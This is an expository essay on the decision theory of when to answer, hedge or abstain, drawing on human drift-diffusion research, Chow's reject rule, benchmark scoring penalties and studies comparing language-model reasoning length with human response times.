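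Dhar and Nowlis (1999), in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, ran five studies of how time pressure affects people's decisions to put off a choice. Time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high, meaning that each option was better in some respects and worse in others, but not when conflict was low. Dhar and Nowlis argue that hurried people use simpler rules in which a strength in one respect cannot make up for a weakness in another. For example, a hurried shopper might pick the camera with the best lens and ignore the price. The shopper then no longer has to weigh lens quality against price, and so has less reason to put off the choice.

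In accumulation terms, the shopper may have lowered the bound, or may have considered fewer features, so that the evidence for one camera no longer cancelled the evidence for the other. We can't tell which from deferral rates alone. We also can't tell whether the hurried choices were worse, since there was no right answer to compare them with. But the result shows that people with less time don't always become more willing to decline.

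Taking away the option to defer also changes which option people choose. Bhatia and Mullett cite experiments by Dhar and Simonson in which people who had to choose were relatively more likely to pick an option that was average in every respect over one that was excellent in one respect and poor in another. In the time-limit model, forcing a choice favours options whose appeal grows slowly, because the person can no longer defer before those options catch up. A forced answer may therefore differ from the one the person was leaning towards when they would have deferred.

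### How other people's answers enter a decision

Suppose you are judging the dots and see that two other people chose "left". Their answers could move your starting point closer to the bound for left. They could also bias the drift, so that you interpret the evidence as favouring left more than it does.

A shifted starting point gives one answer a head start of fixed size, which matters less as more evidence comes in. A biased drift adds to every new piece of evidence, so its total effect grows as long as you keep looking. If the starting point is *z*, with negative values closer to the wrong answer, the chance of being right is

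$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(a+z)}}{1 - e^{-4va}}$$

The table uses this formula for a case in which the other people are wrong.

| Effect of the other people | Accuracy at bound 1 | At bound 2 | At bound 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*z* = 0, *v* = 1) | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Starting point moved to −0.5 | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| Drift cut to 0.3 | 65% | 77% | 86% |
| Drift reversed to −0.3 | 35% | 23% | 14% |

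At a bound of 1, the shifted starting point and the weaker drift cause nearly the same number of errors. A more careful person, with a higher bound, almost completely overcomes the shifted starting point but is still wrong fairly often with the weaker drift. If the bias is strong enough to reverse the drift, being more careful makes the person wrong more often.

Response times distinguish the two effects even where accuracy is the same. With the shifted starting point and a bound of 1, wrong answers take 0.42 units of time on average and right answers take 0.99. The slowest answers are right 88 percent of the time, the same as without interference. With the weaker drift, right and wrong answers both take 0.97 units on average, and slow answers are no more accurate than fast ones.

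Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018), in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, applied this reasoning to two experiments with 69 people in total. They set the difficulty so that each person judged about 70 percent of the displays correctly without help. Two arrows on the display showed what two other players in the room had supposedly chosen. On some trials, the researchers also gave the participant a rule to go along with the other players or to go against them. Following the rule could earn the other players money in one experiment and spare them a loss in the other, but it never changed the participant's own pay.

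Toelch and colleagues fitted six versions of the drift diffusion model to people's choices and response times. The other players' answers shifted the starting point, which represents the answer a person favours at the outset. A rule to agree increased this shift and a rule to disagree reduced it. Without a rule, there was no evidence that the other players' answers changed the drift, the rate at which a person accumulates evidence. Drift fell when the rule was to disagree and breaking it could cost the other players money. Concern about harming others may therefore have slowed people's use of the evidence as well as changing which answer they initially favoured.

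The participants had good reason to trust the arrows too much. If two players are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 84 percent of the time when they agree. But Toelch and colleagues had made up the arrows. Both arrows pointed in the right direction in 40 percent of trials and in the wrong one in 30 percent, so when they agreed, they were right only 57 percent of the time. The participants got no feedback, so they couldn't find this out. Shifting the starting point toward other people's answers is reasonable only if the size of the shift matches how reliable those people are.

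Other studies support a biased drift. Toelch and colleagues discuss two by Germar and colleagues, from 2014 and 2016, which found that social influence changed the drift. In those studies the other players' answers were uninformative because they were right only as often as chance, and Germar and colleagues attributed the effect to social norms. Toelch and colleagues suggest this is why their own results differ. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* treats the change in drift as a sign that social influence alters how adults process what they see.

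*Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* also reports changes in perceptual processing. Its participants gave an answer and their confidence, then saw a partner's choice and could revise their own. This is closer to a user's pushback than Toelch and colleagues' experiments, where the arrows and dots appeared together. The timing matters because a shifted starting point requires people to take in the others' answers before the evidence, and Toelch and colleagues could not check whether their participants did. Treating either mechanism as the general effect of social influence would be premature. Toelch and colleagues' participants also had no option to decline.

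### When longer thought does not correct an error

A biased drift can arise without social pressure. When told that a person drawn at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers is "nerdy", most people guess that the person is an engineer, although lawyers outnumber engineers by 199 to 1. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

Suppose that engineers are four times as likely as lawyers to be described as nerdy. The odds that someone described this way is a lawyer are still about 50 to 1. But a person who gives the group sizes only a tenth of their proper weight, measured in log odds, will be about 70 percent sure that it's an engineer. Underweighting the group sizes makes both the answer and the confidence wrong.

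In *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) gave 151 people 240 problems of this kind and asked how confident they were after each answer. They used language models to measure how strongly each description fitted a stereotype, and varied this separately from the group sizes. About 54 percent of participants relied mainly on the stereotype, 17 percent mainly on the group sizes, and 28 percent weighed the two more evenly.

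In their model, the drift is a weighted sum of the stereotype and the group sizes. People who overweight the stereotype accumulate evidence for the wrong answer whenever the two conflict strongly enough, as in the bottom row of the last table. *Thinking in Vain*, a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that for most participants a single distorted signal drove choice, confidence and response time. The same signal led them to deliberate too little on problems where more thought would have helped and too long on problems where it would not.

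Under the model, accuracy should improve less and less as people become more cautious. *Thinking in Vain* tested this with earlier reasoning experiments on 2,428 people and found that highly biased people who thought longer did not correct substantially more errors. This evidence is less direct, because people who choose to think longer may differ in other ways from those who answer quickly. The result is also limited to people with a strong bias.

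Deliberation can still help if it changes how people weigh the information. *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* found that people used the group sizes more after evaluating statements in favour of doing so. People who evaluated statements in favour of using stereotypes came to rely on stereotypes less, which is hard to explain unless deliberating itself helped. The first result alone could have come from the statements drawing attention to the neglected group sizes. What people think about during the extra time seems to matter more than how long they take.

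### Predictions for other systems under pressure

These results lead to predictions about any system that can answer or decline and that makes decisions in a similar way. If a time limit reduces the evidence and the system keeps the same confidence threshold, it should decline more often, as Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys did after brief displays. Its selective accuracy should hold up if its confidence remains calibrated. If coverage stays the same or rises when the evidence gets worse, the system has lowered its threshold or become overconfident.

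Removing the option to decline should lower accuracy among the answers given, even if the evidence and confidence stay the same. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys were less accurate when they could not take a sure reward instead of answering, because they had to answer on trials they would have preferred to decline. The extra answers should therefore be mostly low-confidence ones. If a demand for an answer also raises confidence in those answers, it has an effect beyond removing the option to decline.

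If pressure to agree with someone else only shifts the starting point, it should have little effect when the evidence is strong. More time or evidence should then reduce the effect further, and the resulting errors should be mostly fast ones. If the pressure biases the drift, it will influence the decision for as long as the system gathers evidence. When the bias is strong enough to reverse the drift, further thought should make the system more confident and more often wrong, and a confidence threshold will not filter out those errors.

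## When a model should answer, hedge or abstain, and what pressure should change

So far, we have made predictions for a given confidence threshold. Once we assign numbers to the payoffs, we can calculate that threshold and work out which kinds of pressure should change a model's replies, and by how much.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, giving it is worth on average

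$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when *p* is greater than the answering threshold, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Solving for *L* gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 0.75 means that the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one. Engineers call this Chow's rule. Chow (1970) described it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input.

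The rule applies to each answer separately, so *t* is the accuracy of the least certain answers a model should give. The model's average accuracy should normally be higher. Chow used this to show that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. If a small rise in the threshold from 0.75 makes a calibrated model abstain on another 100 questions, it would have got about 25 of them wrong.

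The decision to answer depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a threshold of 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. Pressure that lowers confidence from 0.96 to 0.88 should therefore not make the model withdraw its answer. But the probability has to be accurate near the threshold. If a model reports 0.9 for answers that are right only 75 percent of the time, the developer should set the cut-off on reported confidence at 0.9.

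Sometimes the harms of a wrong answer and an abstention can't be measured on the same scale, for instance when a wrong answer loses money and an abstention takes up a doctor's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers two alternatives, which are to fix the error rate among the answers given and answer as many questions as possible, or to fix the share of questions answered (the coverage) and make as few errors as possible. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), the best policy under a cap on abstentions has the same form as Chow's, in that the system declines the cases it is least sure of. A coverage target therefore amounts to a threshold that moves whenever the questions get harder or the evidence gets worse.

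### Grading that rewards guessing, and a proposal to fix it

The usual benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, so *L* and therefore *t* are zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proved that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Ravikumar notes that on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and declining earns 0.

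*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the proof, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains a fabrication.

This grading can rank a model above one that makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Developers choose training data, methods and model versions partly by such scores. Ravikumar adds that some benchmarks are also used as training data, which directly rewards the model for guessing.

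Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt by telling the model to answer each question only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9, though the 2025 paper mistakenly lists 2 for 0.75. Awarding *t* points for abstaining and not penalizing errors leads to the same decisions, and Kalai and colleagues think this version is easier to understand.

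Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in several national exams in India, but telling a model the penalty in its prompt is new. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up acronym, so the appropriate penalty varies. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains will score lower than one that rarely does on some tests and higher on others, and only a perfect model could be best on all of them. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers on each test.

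Kalai and colleagues tried this with four frontier models on SimpleQA, adding a safeguard that makes a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised that model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped all four models at every penalty they tried. When the stated penalty was zero, the models used the two answers to pick the better one instead of abstaining.

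The proposal corrects the incentive, but a model still has to respond to it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested open models and found that they barely followed a stated threshold *t*. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow it.

Outside a benchmark, users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking is consistent with every threshold between 0 and 1. The developer therefore has to choose *t*, or the model has to infer it from what the user wants the answer for.

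### When a hedge is worth more than either

Keep the payoffs of 1 and −3, so that *t* is 0.75, and add a hedge that earns 0.6 if its answer is right and loses 0.6 if it is wrong. The three replies are then worth, on average,

$$\text{flat answer: } 4p - 3 \qquad \text{hedge: } 1.2p - 0.6 \qquad \text{abstention: } 0$$

The model's best choice is to abstain when *p* is below 0.5, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 2.4/2.8 (about 0.86), and answer flatly when it is higher. It should therefore hedge on the day of the Lisbon earthquake, where the estimate is 60 percent. If it couldn't hedge, it should abstain whenever *p* is below 0.75.

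Those payoffs depend on what the listener does. Suppose the listener checks every hedged answer, each check subtracts 0.4 points, and checking misses one wrong answer in fifteen. A right answer then scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A wrong answer loses 0.4 for the check and an average of 3 × 1/15 = 0.2 for missed errors, so it scores −0.6.

Hedging is less useful when listeners ignore caveats or discard answers that have them. If half of them treat a hedge as a flat answer, it is worth 0.8 on average when the answer is right and −1.8 when it is wrong, so it beats abstention only when *p* is above 0.69. If all of them do, a hedge is worth the same as a flat answer, and the model should abstain when *p* is below 0.75. If half of them instead discard any hedged answer, a flat answer is better than a hedge once *p* reaches about 0.79. A developer needs some idea of how users read a phrase like "probably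 Saturday" to set these thresholds.

A hedge that states an honest probability has another advantage, which is that it can serve listeners whose stakes the model doesn't know. Use the version of the scoring that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for no answer, and suppose that listeners' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model states a probability *q*. Listeners with thresholds below *q* act on the answer and the rest do without it. If the answer is really right with probability *p*, the average payoff is

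$$pq + \int_q^1 t\,dt = pq + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

which is highest when *q* = *p*. The model does best by reporting what it believes. At *p* = 0.6 the honest hedge is worth 0.68 on average, a flat answer that everyone acts on 0.60, and an abstention 0.50. This payoff is a constant minus half the Brier score, apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right. Moon notes a general form of this result, in which scoring rules that reward honest probabilities are mixtures of simple threshold scores like Chow's.

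The argument assumes that listeners compare the model's stated confidence with their own threshold and that this confidence is accurate. Hedging is therefore harder than abstaining, because to decide whether to abstain, a model only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above or below *t*. Some hedges are also pointless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of naming someone's birthday with a confidence of 1 in 365. Its scoring proposal leaves hedges out, as does the 2026 version.

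### What a smaller budget should do

Suppose a model has time *T* to choose between two answers that start out equally likely. In a drift diffusion model with a drift of 1, its net evidence at time *T* is normally distributed with variance *T* and a mean of +*T* if the first answer is right or −*T* if the second is. Evidence of *x* gives log odds of 2*x* in favor of the first answer, so the model is more than 75 percent sure of one answer when *x* is more than ½ ln 3, about 0.55, from zero. If it answers only in those cases, it answers correctly with probability Φ((*T* − 0.55)/√*T*), answers wrongly with probability Φ((−*T* − 0.55)/√*T*), and otherwise abstains.

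The table shows the effect of cutting the budget to a quarter, with right answers scoring 1 point and wrong answers −3.

| Budget *T* | Policy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold 0.75 | 73% | 92% | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | Threshold 0.75 | 33% | 83% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | Coverage kept at 73% | 73% | 74% | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | Answer everything | 100% | 69% | −0.23 |

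The model should keep its threshold unchanged, even though it then answers fewer than half as many questions as before. To keep answering 73 percent of the questions, it would have to accept answers it is only 59 percent sure of. The extra answers are right 67 percent of the time, but at these payoffs each one loses about 0.32 points on average. The model would then score slightly worse overall than if it answered no questions.

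Moon gives a formula, here rescaled to points, that explains the signs in the last column:

$$\text{average score} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{\text{selective accuracy} - t}{1-t}$$

A policy gains over constant abstention only if its selective accuracy is above *t*. In the third row it has slipped to 74 percent.

Selective accuracy also falls in the second row, from 92 to 83 percent, although the model behaves correctly. In the earlier drift diffusion example with a time limit, selective accuracy stayed at 88 percent because every answer came at the same bound. Here the evidence accumulates until time runs out, so confidence ends up far above the threshold for many answers when the budget is long, but for few when it is short. A drop in selective accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has lowered its threshold. A drop below *t* is much better evidence, because a calibrated model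 that keeps to the threshold would fall that far only by chance.

The model's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well on the smaller budget. If the model answered every question, the AUROC of its confidence would fall from about 0.80 to 0.66. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at both budgets, but on the smaller one it has less evidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. An experimenter who cuts a model's reasoning short and sees AUROC fall should therefore check calibration before concluding that the cut has damaged the model's ability to judge its own uncertainty.

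A smaller compute budget alone should make a model abstain more often, without changing its confidence threshold for answering. A deadline can also change the threshold, but only if it changes the consequences of answering or abstaining, as when someone must act within a minute and having no answer is itself harmful.

### Bounds when abstention is allowed

In the shrinking-budget example, the model used all the time it had. A model that can stop early also needs a rule for how confident it must be before it stops. Frazier and Yu showed that when people must choose between two answers by a deadline, the confidence they require before answering should fall to even odds by that deadline. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* found much the same in simulations, where the required confidence fell almost to even odds. The simulated decision-makers had to answer by the deadline, however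 weak the evidence, to avoid a penalty for being late.

Abstention changes this. In the 60–40 coin example, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, abstaining earns 0 and each toss deducts 0.01. You calculate the last row of the table first, where no tosses are left. There, answering is better than abstaining if you are more than 75 percent sure. That requires one side to lead by at least three, because a lead of three makes you 77 percent sure and a lead of two only 69 percent. You then work backwards, comparing the value of answering, abstaining and tossing again at each lead.

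| Tosses left | Give up at a lead of | Keep tossing at | Answer at | Answer at, if you may not abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | never | 0 to 5 | 6 or more | 4 or more |
| 3 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 or more | 3 or more |
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 or more | 2 or more |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more | 1 or more |
| 0 | 2 or less | no tosses left | 3 or more | any lead, or a guess |

The lead needed to answer falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not abstaining is allowed. When it is allowed, though, the required lead never falls below three, the smallest lead that gives more than 75 percent confidence. If evidence arrived continuously, the required lead would stop falling at exactly 75 percent confidence.

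The middle column shows why. With one toss left and a lead of three, answering at once is worth 0.09 points. Another toss is worth 0.18 after subtracting the penalty for taking it, because if it goes against you, you can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. A toss is worth taking only if it might change whether you answer. As time runs out, only beliefs close to the threshold can still cross it, so the range in which continuing is worthwhile shrinks towards *t*.

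Frazier and Yu's proof doesn't cover this case, because the penalty for abstaining is too small. Relative to a right answer, abstaining loses 1 − *t* times as much as a wrong answer does, which is a quarter here, and their proof requires at least half. But a simpler argument shows that the answering bound still can't rise as a fixed deadline approaches. Extra time never makes you worse off, because you can ignore it. So if you should answer at a given lead with four more tosses available, you should also answer at that lead with only three.

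The table's region for giving up early exists only because each toss carries a penalty. In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which gathering evidence carries no penalty but the opportunity may vanish. A company watches a job applicant during an interview and must make an offer before a competitor does. It should make an offer only if the expected value of hiring the applicant is positive. But except in degenerate cases, it gains nothing by rejecting the applicant early, because waiting carries no penalty and the evidence may improve. Campbell and colleagues warn that when deadlines are random, the best bound may not fall steadily and may even jump, so the pattern in the table applies to deadlines known in advance.

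Reasoning takes a language model compute and time, so the same logic supports quitting a hopeless attempt. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out this rule for abstaining partway through a model's reasoning. The confidence level at which a model stops to answer matters just as much. A model that stops as soon as it reaches 75 percent, when it could reason much further with little extra compute, gives up the chance to find out that it is wrong.

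### Sorting what users say

Under Chow's rule, a model decides whether to answer by comparing the probability *p* that its answer is right with a threshold *t*. A user's message should affect the decision only by changing *p*, *t* or how long the model reasons. Suppose a model has said that it can't tell which day the Lisbon earthquake happened, or has named a day with some doubt.

| Message | Effect on confidence | Effect on the threshold |
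|---|---|---|
| "You counted 1800 as a leap year." | Yes, after checking | None |
| "A rough guess is fine, it's for a pub quiz." | None | Lower |
| "I'm having the date engraved on a plaque." | None | Higher |
| "Keep it short, I'm in a hurry." | Only through shorter reasoning | None |
| "Just tell me!" | None | None |

The first message adds evidence, the next two change the payoffs, and the last does neither. The user in a hurry has reduced the reasoning budget, so the model should abstain more readily, as it would with any smaller budget.

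Bayes' rule gives a test for whether a message is evidence. A message *m* changes the odds that the model's answer is right by the ratio

$$\frac{P(m \mid \text{answer right})}{P(m \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

If users are equally likely to write "Just tell me!" in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if a user writes it in capital letters or repeats it four times.

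A demand for a plain answer can still change what the model should do, even when the stakes are the same, because it may rule out hedging. With the earlier payoffs, a model that is 60 or 80 percent sure would normally hedge. If the user will read only a bare answer, the model should answer when it is 80 percent sure, which is above the 75 percent threshold for answering rather than abstaining, and abstain when it is 60 percent sure. If it can't abstain either, it should give the answer it thinks most likely. The user's impatience should never make it change that answer from "Saturday" to "Sunday".

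### Hard cases

A historian reads a model's answer about the day an event happened and replies only, "No, that's wrong." That reply can be good evidence even without an argument. If historians object to 10 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, an objection lowers the odds that the answer is right to 1/8 of what they were. For a model that was 90 percent sure, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 8, or a probability of about 53 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, the model should withdraw the answer or hedge, but it still has no grounds for giving any other particular day.

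If the objection comes instead from a member of the public, the model should still stand by its answer. Suppose members of the public object to 40 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. The ratio is 2/3, which leaves the model 86 percent sure. If the user claims to be a historian, but only half the people who claim this are historians, then people who make the claim object to 25 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones overall, and the model should be 76 percent sure. These percentages are invented, and a model would have to estimate the real ones. But disagreement is clearly evidence, even without reasons, and how much it should count depends on how reliably the person tends to know the answer.

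A second "No" from the same person carries almost no new information, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the model is right. If the model treated each objection as fresh evidence from a member of the public, its confidence would fall from 90 percent to 86, 80 and then 73, and it would abandon its answer after three objections. This resembles the biased drift in the experiments on social influence, where the same outside opinion keeps biasing the evidence. A milder challenge, such as "Are you sure?", may give the model little information, but it is a reasonable cue to check the calculation, and the model can use the result as evidence.

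Appeals to high stakes are harder to sort. A user writes, "I'll lose my job if I don't have an answer by five." Let abstaining now cost *a* points instead of nothing. Comparing the two expected values gives a new threshold:

$$t = \frac{L - a}{1 + L}$$

If *a* is 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer is still 3, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But a wrong answer might also get the user fired, and if that raises its penalty to 7, the threshold returns to 0.75. The user's message shows that the answer matters, but not whether abstaining or answering wrongly would be worse, so the model may have to ask.

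When a user says that a rough guess is fine, the model should lower its threshold for answering only to the extent that the user would bear the loss from a wrong answer. It can lower the threshold for a quiz question, because a wrong answer harms nobody else. It should be more cautious when the user asks how many people an elevator can carry, because a wrong answer could endanger the passengers.

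### When refusing to guess is unhelpful

One could object that all this would make a model unhelpful. People often want a best guess and know that it may be wrong. They would soon stop asking a colleague who answered every uncertain question with "I can't say."

The shrinking-budget example shows how much too much caution can lower a model's score. Suppose a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so that the right threshold is 0.5. On the small budget, a model that always gave its more likely answer would score 0.38 on average, while one that kept to a threshold of 0.75 would score 0.22, about 40% less.

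But this objection is to a threshold that is too high for the task, which is also wrong under Chow's rule. When the penalty for errors is small, *t* is low and the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues interpret "make your best guess if unsure" to mean that errors carry no penalty. Hedging removes much of the remaining difficulty, since a user who hears "probably Saturday, perhaps 60 percent" has the guess and can decide what to do with it. An abstention can also be useful if it includes what the model has ruled out or how to find the answer.

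The objection is stronger when a user's insistence is evidence about the payoffs. A user who has been told that any answer has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and who still wants one, has probably decided that a guess is worth having. The model can reasonably treat this as a change in the payoffs and give the guess, labelled as one, provided the user would bear the loss. This inference depends on the user knowing the risk, and repeated demands don't strengthen it. No amount of insistence is a reason to drop the label or raise the stated confidence above 60 percent.

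## Whether reasoning in language models works like accumulating evidence

Most of the theory so far comes from experiments in which people and monkeys watch moving dots. Each frame brings new evidence with its own noise, so watching longer improves accuracy in a predictable way. A language model asked for the date of the Lisbon earthquake has the whole question from the start. Unless it searches the web or runs a program, generating more tokens lets it do more computation but brings in no new information, and each token depends on the ones before it. A token is therefore neither a unit of time nor an independent sample of evidence, so the formulas for human decisions may not apply to language models.

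### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, turned the moving-dots task into text. A model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and then has to decide which of two target letters appeared more often. The basic version has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Xue and colleagues tested seven fairly small models, each using at most 12 billion parameters per token. They filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply at every turn but the last, so each model saw the full sequence. They then ran each trial in two versions with the same history, one where the model answered at once and one where it reasoned first.

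As with the coins, the right method is to keep a running total in which every target letter counts equally. To find out how much each letter really counted, Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel, which is the set of weights *w* in the regression

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\,x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *y*ₜ is how strongly the model's output scores on trial *t* favour the first target over the second. The value of *x*ₜᵢ is +1 if the letter at position *i* is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is neither. The constant *b* is a general bias towards one answer, and ε is the variation that the letters don't explain. A model that counts correctly has a flat kernel. If the last letter had five times the weight of a letter in the middle, it would outweigh four middle letters that favoured the other target.

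When the models answered at once, the last letters had by far the most weight in the kernel, the first had a little extra, and the middle ones had little. In five of the seven conditions, the average log loss (a penalty based on the probability given to the right answer) was worse than if the models had put 50 percent on each letter every time. A model can do worse than 50–50 on this measure and still be right most of the time, for example if it is 90 percent sure of every answer and right 60 percent of the time. But a calibrated model can't do worse than 50–50 on average, so at least some of these direct answers were overconfident.

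Reasoning improved the results at every sequence length and made the kernel nearly flat. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. The number of reasoning tokens grew steeply with the number of letters and fell only slightly when one target had a clearer lead. We would expect this from an exact count, which must go through nearly every letter whatever the lead. A decision-maker who stopped at a fixed level of confidence would have saved more effort on the clearer sequences.

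Xue and colleagues think that reasoning builds a total that the models lack when they answer directly. But the models may already form the total while reading, and reasoning may only help them use it. Xue and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not look for a running count in the models' internal activity, and they cite earlier work that found a production model tracking a character count internally to predict line breaks. They also had no human comparison group, and larger models may be better at counting without reasoning.

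In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and learned after each game whether their answer was right. Over the ten games, they gave less and less probability to the right answer and more weight to the last letter, even though the feedback could have taught them to weigh the letters evenly. They also became more confident, putting more of their probability on a single reply. Because the conversation got longer with every game, the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the length.

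### Fitting people and models with one equation

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared models with people. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the correct button in about 61 percent of them, compared with 68 percent for the best possible strategy.

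The equation that Guiomar and colleagues fitted to each player includes a memory parameter, β. If β is zero, all the evidence keeps its full weight. If β is positive, evidence from *k* rounds ago has a weight of e^(−βk), so with β = 0.2, evidence from ten rounds ago counts 14 percent as much as the latest. If β is negative, early evidence counts most. Another parameter measures how reliably the player's final choice follows from the evidence in memory.

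In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning generally moved β towards zero and made the final choice follow the evidence more closely. The loss in success from using evidence poorly shrank by 10.9 percentage points. The loss from choosing buttons poorly shrank by only 3.0 points, and the models still chose which buttons to press less well than people did. A model that gathers its own evidence, for example by searching the web, may therefore need more than extra reasoning to gather it well.

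Guiomar and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In an example game where the evidence first favoured button C and later A, the activity moved from a pattern associated with C to one associated with A when the model reasoned at length. At low effort, the activity stayed near the C pattern. The model held on to early evidence, which is the opposite of the error in the letter task, where the latest evidence got too much weight. Models seem to weigh evidence unevenly when they answer directly or hurriedly, but the direction of the error depends on the model and the task.

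### The dispute over reasoning length and human response times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which ranged from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's speed in seconds depends more on hardware than on effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between time and tokens averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type. Between the averages for each type it was 0.97, but there were only seven types.

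In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had shown that the reasoning tokens affect the model's answers.

Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family, on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people took longer with two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have simply learned from their training data that harder problems have longer solutions.

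*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises two other criticisms. Hu had argued separately that a reasoning trace may help a model produce its next tokens without describing the computation behind the answer. Dujmović compared the finding to a likeness between a bird and a car, which can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation still needs explaining, and that a trace's length can reflect how demanding a problem is even if the trace is not faithful. They did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

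Hu and Wang then ran their own test with both gpt-oss models at three effort settings. The correlation with human times barely varied between settings. They take this as a sign that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only caps the total effort. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, so the correlation had little chance to change.

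Their arithmetic results are more informative. Harder sums, such as those with more digits or with carrying, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. These results count against Vankov and colleagues' claim, based on only 12 problems, that token use doesn't depend on a sum's difficulty. They don't refute Vankov and colleagues' other point, because a model can write more on harder problems without needing the extra tokens.

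Whether a model needs to reason before answering seems to depend on the task. A model that can already solve a problem directly gains nothing from more tokens, whereas the models in the letter task did much better when they reasoned from the same history. The correlation with how long people take also varies. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it even after correcting for the length of the problem, which affects reading time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on 50 made-up words. Where the correlation does appear, difficulty may simply be a common cause, an explanation that *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examined with content moderation dilemmas.

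### Persistence on problems that go wrong

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues to see whether people and models differ in when they give up, even if they agree on which problems are hard. The main test used 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Problems that took people longer again tended to take models more tokens, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

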